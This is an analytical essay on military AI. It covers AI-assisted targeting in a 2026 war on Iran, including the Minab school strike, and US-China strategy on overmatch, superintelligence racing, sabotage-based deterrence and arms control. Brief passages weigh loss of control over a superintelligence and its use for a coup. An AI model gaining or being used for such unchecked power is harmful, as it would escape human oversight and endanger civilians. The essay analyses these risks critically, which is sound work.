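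The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026 tested AI targeting on a large scale. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. In Iran, its successor, the Maven Smart System made by Palantir, combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Staff used it to find and rank possible targets and to plan strikes on them.

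American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, the regional commander, called it nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). After 38 days the total had reached 13,000.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to AI, let alone to any one model. Aircraft, missiles and years of earlier intelligence work also differed from 2003. Kane and Chaudhry write that Maven used Claude to generate and rank the first day's targets. However, according to Fields (2026) in *Musk's Grok chatbot used to launch thousands of missiles at Iran*, Stanley credited Grok with enabling strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. He said this in support of the government's attempt to protect the data center of Grok's developer from a pollution lawsuit,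 so he had a reason to stress Grok's importance.

Still, the campaign is good evidence that a military with AI can plan strikes very quickly, but weaker evidence of overmatch, because Iran remained able to respond. On March 26 Hegseth claimed that no military had ever been "so quickly and effectively neutralized". The next day Iranian drones and missiles hit an American base in Saudi Arabia, wounding more than a dozen service members and destroying a radar aircraft. By the end of April Iran controlled the Strait of Hormuz, and The New York Times' *The U.S. Military Was Losing Its Edge. After Iran, Everyone Knows It* (2026) argued that Iran had the stronger negotiating position.

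### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A Bloomberg investigation found that at least 123 of the dead were children.

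*五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarizes what American officials told reporters about how the error happened. Years earlier, intelligence staff had listed the site as military. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not linked to the main intelligence database. Some staff at the regional headquarters expected Maven to flag outdated target information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it.

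AI's share of the blame is disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes that a human made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its own inquiry by late October. Bad data can cause such a mistake without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on outdated information about its location.

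But speed probably makes such errors harder to catch. If an analyst needs one hour to check a target properly, checking 1,000 targets takes 1,000 hours. A headquarters that wants to strike them all within a day must have a very large staff, do the checks in advance, or trust the machine. Installing a newer model within 30 days would not have corrected the entry in the database. A model might have spotted the soccer field if someone had given it recent images and asked it to look for signs of civilian use, but that kind of check takes time to design and test.

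### Why China would be a harder test

The United States spends more than 100 times as much on its military as Iran does, and it chose when the war began. In a war over Taiwan, China would probably choose the timing, and it would also be using its own AI. Maven depends on satellites, communications links and data centers, and the satellites and links are obvious targets for a Chinese opening attack. American forces might have to fight with old information or none, against ships and launchers that keep moving.

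Chinese forces have weaknesses too. They have not fought a major war since 1979, and the last chapter of *Peace Disease*, a study of China's readiness for battle (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), is about how an opponent could exploit its shortcomings. But the Iran campaign did not test whether Maven would help an American commander do that.

### Selective overmatch

More than two years before Hegseth's memorandum, researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, assumed that the United States could not stay superior in every kind of cyber operation. In *Creating Selective Overmatch*, Wingfield, Hodgson and colleagues (2023) argued that it should therefore choose where it most needs an advantage over China and concentrate its effort there. Hegseth, by contrast, wanted AI in "every aspect of the Department".

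Wingfield and colleagues wrote for Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations on computer networks. The command practices "persistent engagement", confronting hostile hackers continuously, often outside American networks. Wingfield and colleagues consider this useful but of limited success. They propose that the command start with "influence points", the parts of a country's political, economic or social strength that matter most to the outcome. One might be a rail network China needs to move troops to the coast. Planners would list such points in both countries, decide which to attack and which to defend, and combine cyber operations with other military action against them. Planners would also decide which missions to postpone, hand over or abandon.

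The same reasoning can apply to AI and Taiwan. CSIS's *The Next Offset* argues that enthusiasm for technology, including AI, has crowded out a sound plan for fighting China, and that such a plan should focus on quickly striking the core of the invasion force. The Pentagon could therefore test whether a model helps crews find troop ships after losing their satellites, which would be more useful to a commander than counting how many people have logged in.

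Wingfield and colleagues had not tested selective overmatch, and they recommended war games and experiments before any change in how the military organizes its cyber forces. A cyber advantage often depends on a secret flaw in the enemy's software, so demonstrating the advantage to deter an attack may lead the enemy to repair the flaw. Planners could also seek overmatch in the wrong area. China would decide whether to attempt an invasion or a blockade, and a force designed to sink an invasion fleet would be much less useful against a blockade.

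## Superintelligence proposals and the arms-race objection

Selective overmatch would leave China level with the United States, or ahead of it, in many kinds of warfare. Other strategists want an advantage in every kind, and propose that the United States be first to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. They expect that whoever has it could defeat anyone who does not. China would have good reason to respond to such an attempt, and its response could leave the United States less safe.

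### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to take over AI research within a few years and compress a decade of progress into a year or less. He predicted that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). He thought a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991.

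In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at every mental task. AGI is a lower bar than superintelligence and might not be decisive. Katzke and Futerman point out that the advantage could go to the country that spreads AGI through its economy rather than the one that builds it first.

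The best argument for racing is that China will race anyway. If superintelligence would decide a war, China's leaders can see that too. They could promise to hold back, but the promise would be hard to verify, because algorithms are easy to hide and a data center training a dangerous model looks much like one training a chatbot. American restraint might only let China build superintelligence first. Aschenbrenner also thought a large lead would help diplomacy. The United States could offer China a share of the peaceful benefits in return for giving up its own program, an offer China would have little reason to accept while it still hoped to win.

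### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in 1978 why this reasoning can go wrong. Many of the things a state does to protect itself "decrease the security of others", he wrote, a problem known as the security dilemma (quoted in Scharre 2021, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*). Suppose the United States builds software to find mobile missile launchers that threaten its ships near Taiwan. The same software could help it destroy China's nuclear missiles, so China builds more of them or automates part of the decision to launch. Both countries are now in more danger, even if neither wanted to attack.

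Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when attacking was easier than defending and when nobody could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Superintelligence, as its advocates describe it, meets both conditions. They expect it to overcome any defense, and the same model could protect one country's networks or break into another's.

Making a rival less secure is not always a mistake, though. Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who argued that it can deter an aggressor and that competing is sometimes rational even when the rival will arm in response. The harm comes from that response, so the case for restraint is weak if the rival would have armed anyway.

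In 2018, Michael Klare, a longtime critic of Pentagon strategy, applied similar reasoning to overmatch in The Nation's *Why ‘Overmatch’ Is Overkill*. He argued that permanent American superiority requires every rival to accept subordination. China and Russia would refuse, he wrote, and the policy would "goad" them into "a perpetual struggle to overcome their inferior status". He expected rivals to keep finding ways around American advantages while the cost drained the United States. He preferred negotiating parity, as Washington and Moscow eventually did with nuclear weapons.

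Klare was predicting how China would react, but he had little evidence of how much of its buildup was a reaction. China had been modernizing its forces since the 1990s, long before the 2017 strategy. Parity is also harder to define for AI than for warheads, which inspectors can count. And American forces would have to cross the Pacific to defend Taiwan, so equal forces might not be enough. Still, his prediction can be right even if only part of China's effort is a response, and the competition can be expensive even if China does not catch up.

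### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the case for racing lead to the opposite conclusion. They assume that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. China and Russia would then have strong reasons to stop an American project before it finished.

Nuclear weapons make the danger worse. Superintelligence could be decisive against a nuclear power only if it undermined that country's ability to retaliate, perhaps by locating all its missile submarines. A government that expected to lose its deterrent might first risk a limited attack on American data centers or chip factories, using cyberweapons or conventional missiles.

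Katzke and Futerman see only a few ways for the United States to avoid this. Its rivals might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might try to hide the project, but one that needs so much electricity and so many chips is unlikely to stay secret. Or China might think it could win, in which case the race would be too close to leave time for safety work.

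Espionage doesn't solve the problem, because if China can steal American research, it keeps pace, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack. In the spring of 2026 the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). That accusation fits the possibility that China can steal the research.

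A country that avoided war would still have to control what it built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but they argue that racing for a decisive advantage makes it more likely. An advantage that grew slowly would give rivals time to catch up, so a decisive one has to come from very rapid progress, which leaves little time to develop methods of control. If the government did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, so a race meant to defend democracy could make a coup much easier.

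The argument depends on AI causing a sudden leap in military power. If AI improves weapons gradually, China has less reason to strike first, and the United States has less reason to race. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge this. They also say that the United States can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence, so their argument does not rule out most of what the Pentagon is doing.

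A stronger objection to Katzke and Futerman's proposed treaty is that inspectors might not be able to distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI. They expect inspectors to recognize such a project by its enormous data centers, but private companies build the largest data centers for paying customers, and several of those companies openly say they are trying to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman also concede that a treaty would be harder to verify if training were spread across many sites or algorithms needed fewer chips.

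### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, former AI commission chair Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also expect rivals to attack a superintelligence project, but they think the threat of attack could keep the peace. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) rejects a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because China would not simply wait for it to succeed.

"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one country seems close to AI that would let it dominate the others, a rival can spy on the project, then covertly corrupt its training runs, then openly attack its power supply or computers, and finally bomb the data centers. Neither country tries, because each knows its project would fail, which makes this a form of deterrence by denial. Hendrycks and his coauthors thought the great powers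 were already roughly in this position. They wanted governments to make it more stable by agreeing on which actions would provoke which responses, and by building data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

A government would find it much harder to know when to carry out a threat of sabotage than a threat of nuclear retaliation. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage has to come before the superintelligence exists, when a rival may not know how close it is, and a government that fears waiting too long may attack an ordinary commercial project. The sabotage may also achieve little, because a company with copies of its model can resume training elsewhere. The United States might well treat the bombing of a data center in Texas as the start of a war. If it expected such an attack, it could spread its computers out or bury them, which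 would make its intentions even harder to judge.

### A game of restraint

A simple game shows where the disagreement lies. The United States and China each choose whether to race or hold back. The numbers are illustrative and represent how good each outcome is for each country.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 4 each | US 0, China 3 |
| US races | US 3, China 0 | 2 each |

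Both countries do best if both restrain, but a country that restrains alone does worst. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each country, racing alone 3, a mutual race 2, and restraining alone 0. If the United States thinks there is a 60 percent chance that China will restrain, restraint is worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 on average and racing is worth 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6, so the United States races. At 70 percent, restraint is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7. Restraint is the better choice only if the United States thinks China is more than two-thirds likely to restrain, so inspections that raise American confidence from 60 to 70 percent could prevent a race.

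If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, the United States does better by racing, whatever China does, even if inspectors could prove that China had stopped. It gets 5 by racing and 4 by restraining if China restrains, and 2 by racing and 0 by restraining if China races.

Game theorists call the first version a trust dilemma and the second a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think the real situation is a very favorable trust dilemma. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, restraining alone 0 and a mutual race 1 (their table has the two middle values swapped). Restraint is then the better choice if the other side is more than one-ninth likely to restrain, so even poor inspections might be enough. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would use sabotage to make racing alone less attractive. If the threat of sabotage cut the lone racer's payoff from 5 to 1, restraint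 would be the better choice if the other side were more than 40 percent likely to restrain.

The dispute therefore depends on what sole possession of overmatch is worth. If superintelligence would make the United States permanently safe, with little risk of war or loss of control, racing could be worth far more than 5. If the project would probably start a war, even 3 is too high. Katzke and Futerman concede that a government concerned only with its own survival might accept a large risk. Such a government might estimate a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it races, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it holds back. Racing then looks safer, although the 20 percent probably depends on whether China expects the United States to race.

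### Whether it is an arms race

In 2021 Scharre concluded that there was no AI arms race. He used political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires abnormally fast growth in two rivals' military spending, driven by their competition. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget.

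American spending has grown since then. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems in fiscal 2026. Compared with the earlier $5 billion, that would be growth of about 18 percent a year, but the two figures cover different things. In January 2026 President Trump called for a total military budget of $1.5 trillion in fiscal 2027, about 50 percent more than the year before. That increase would easily pass Wallace's threshold, though most of the money would not go to AI. China's announced military budget has been growing by only about 7 percent a year. It omits some military spending, but the available evidence suggests that only the United States is close to meeting the definition.

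Scharre left out private spending on AI because most of it does not pay for weapons. That makes sense for chatbots and office software, but if Aschenbrenner is right that the first superintelligence will decide wars, commercial data centers are part of the competition. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026, mostly on such infrastructure. Much of this spending is for commercial profit, so it does not fit Wallace's definition, but Chinese planners can't assume it has no military use.

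Scharre was more worried about safety than about the "arms race" label, because militaries that think they are in a race may cut corners on testing. His example was the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem that later caused a crash, killing 19 service members. He advised governments not to talk about an "AI arms race", because rivals might respond by rushing too. Hegseth used the phrase in his January 2026 memorandum.

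Speed in battle creates a similar problem. If one side lets machines decide when to fire, the other may have to do the same to keep up, even if both would rather keep humans in charge. Scharre compares this to automated stock trading, which has caused sudden market crashes. Regulators can halt trading when prices move too fast, but nobody can halt a war between two great powers in the same way.

### What China says and what its army buys

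China officially rejects the goal of overmatch. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, it urged countries, especially major powers, not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. Since 2019, its defense white papers have also promoted "intelligentized" warfare, meaning warfare built around AI. The two positions are compatible if China wants to prevent American superiority without claiming to want its own. But a country that was behind would have reason to oppose overmatch publicly, whatever it planned to do later.

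China's military is investing in selected areas of AI. Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China’s military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an algorithm meant to cover blind spots in a frigate's air defenses and a January test in which one soldier supervised about 200 drones. Sophie Wushuang Yi, a researcher at Tsinghua University, said Chinese academics openly admit their country cannot currently close the overall gap with the United States in military AI.

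*Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimated that the Chinese military spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. The estimate is now old, and it was based on public contracts, so it would have missed secret programs. Neither the estimate nor the projects reported in *Defense News* show a Chinese program to reach superintelligence first, which weakens the claim that China is already in that race. However, a secret program might leave no public evidence, and Chinese companies could reach superintelligence without such a program.

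### The Trump–Xi talks

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at several meetings in 2026. In September they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, although CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs. They also established a regular AI dialogue, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" only because Trump has renamed all AI "super intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese version, which uses "AI". Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

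Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the Chinese state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports only that Xi said AI should always remain under human control, and doesn't mention a military commitment. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

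The agreement also does not limit the competition for a lead. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to stay ahead, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that China rents in other countries.

### Reaction or plan

Timing is one way to tell whether China is reacting to the United States or following its own plans. China's national AI plan, which aimed for world leadership by 2030, came out in July 2017, five months before the White House made overmatch a national goal. The White House strategy therefore can't have caused the Chinese plan, although the Third Offset of 2014 might have contributed.

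The kinds of systems China buys are also evidence of whether it is reacting to the United States or following its own plans. Software that jams American drones is probably a response to them. China may want software that advises commanders for its own reasons, and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown told Defense News that Chinese military leaders value it because most of their people have never fought in a war. But another analyst expected China to learn from how the United States used AI against Iran, so a program that serves China's own plans can also be a reaction to the United States.

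The most useful evidence would come from a change in American policy. If the United States slowed down and China did too, it would probably mean that China had been reacting to the United States. Chip sales offer a partial test. After Washington allowed exports of Nvidia's H200, Bessent reported few Chinese orders and attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips. China therefore seems to have kept pursuing self-sufficiency after the pressure eased. But it may have learned from earlier export controls not to depend on American suppliers, and it has little reason to change course if it expects the next president to reverse the concession.

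### Using a lead to buy time

Supporters of a large lead reply that such a lead makes AI safer. A developer only days ahead of its rivals would be overtaken if it stopped to test a dangerous model, but a lead of several months would leave time for testing. They argue that the United States should stay ahead so that it can slow down when the risks are greatest.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has supported both a lead for democracies and slower AI development. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 essay in which he wanted democracies to use AI to "achieve robust military superiority". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

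If the American lead in models is about six months, as recent reports put it, a single wait of 60 to 90 days would use up a third to a half of it, and two 90-day waits would use up all of it, assuming China did not slow down. The loss might be smaller, because Chinese developers learn partly by copying American models and would have less to copy if the next ones came later. It is also unclear how much safety work anyone could finish in 60 to 90 days.

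The United States could keep its whole lead if China waited just as long. But that would require an agreement to slow down, and both presidents had rejected calls to do so in September, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).
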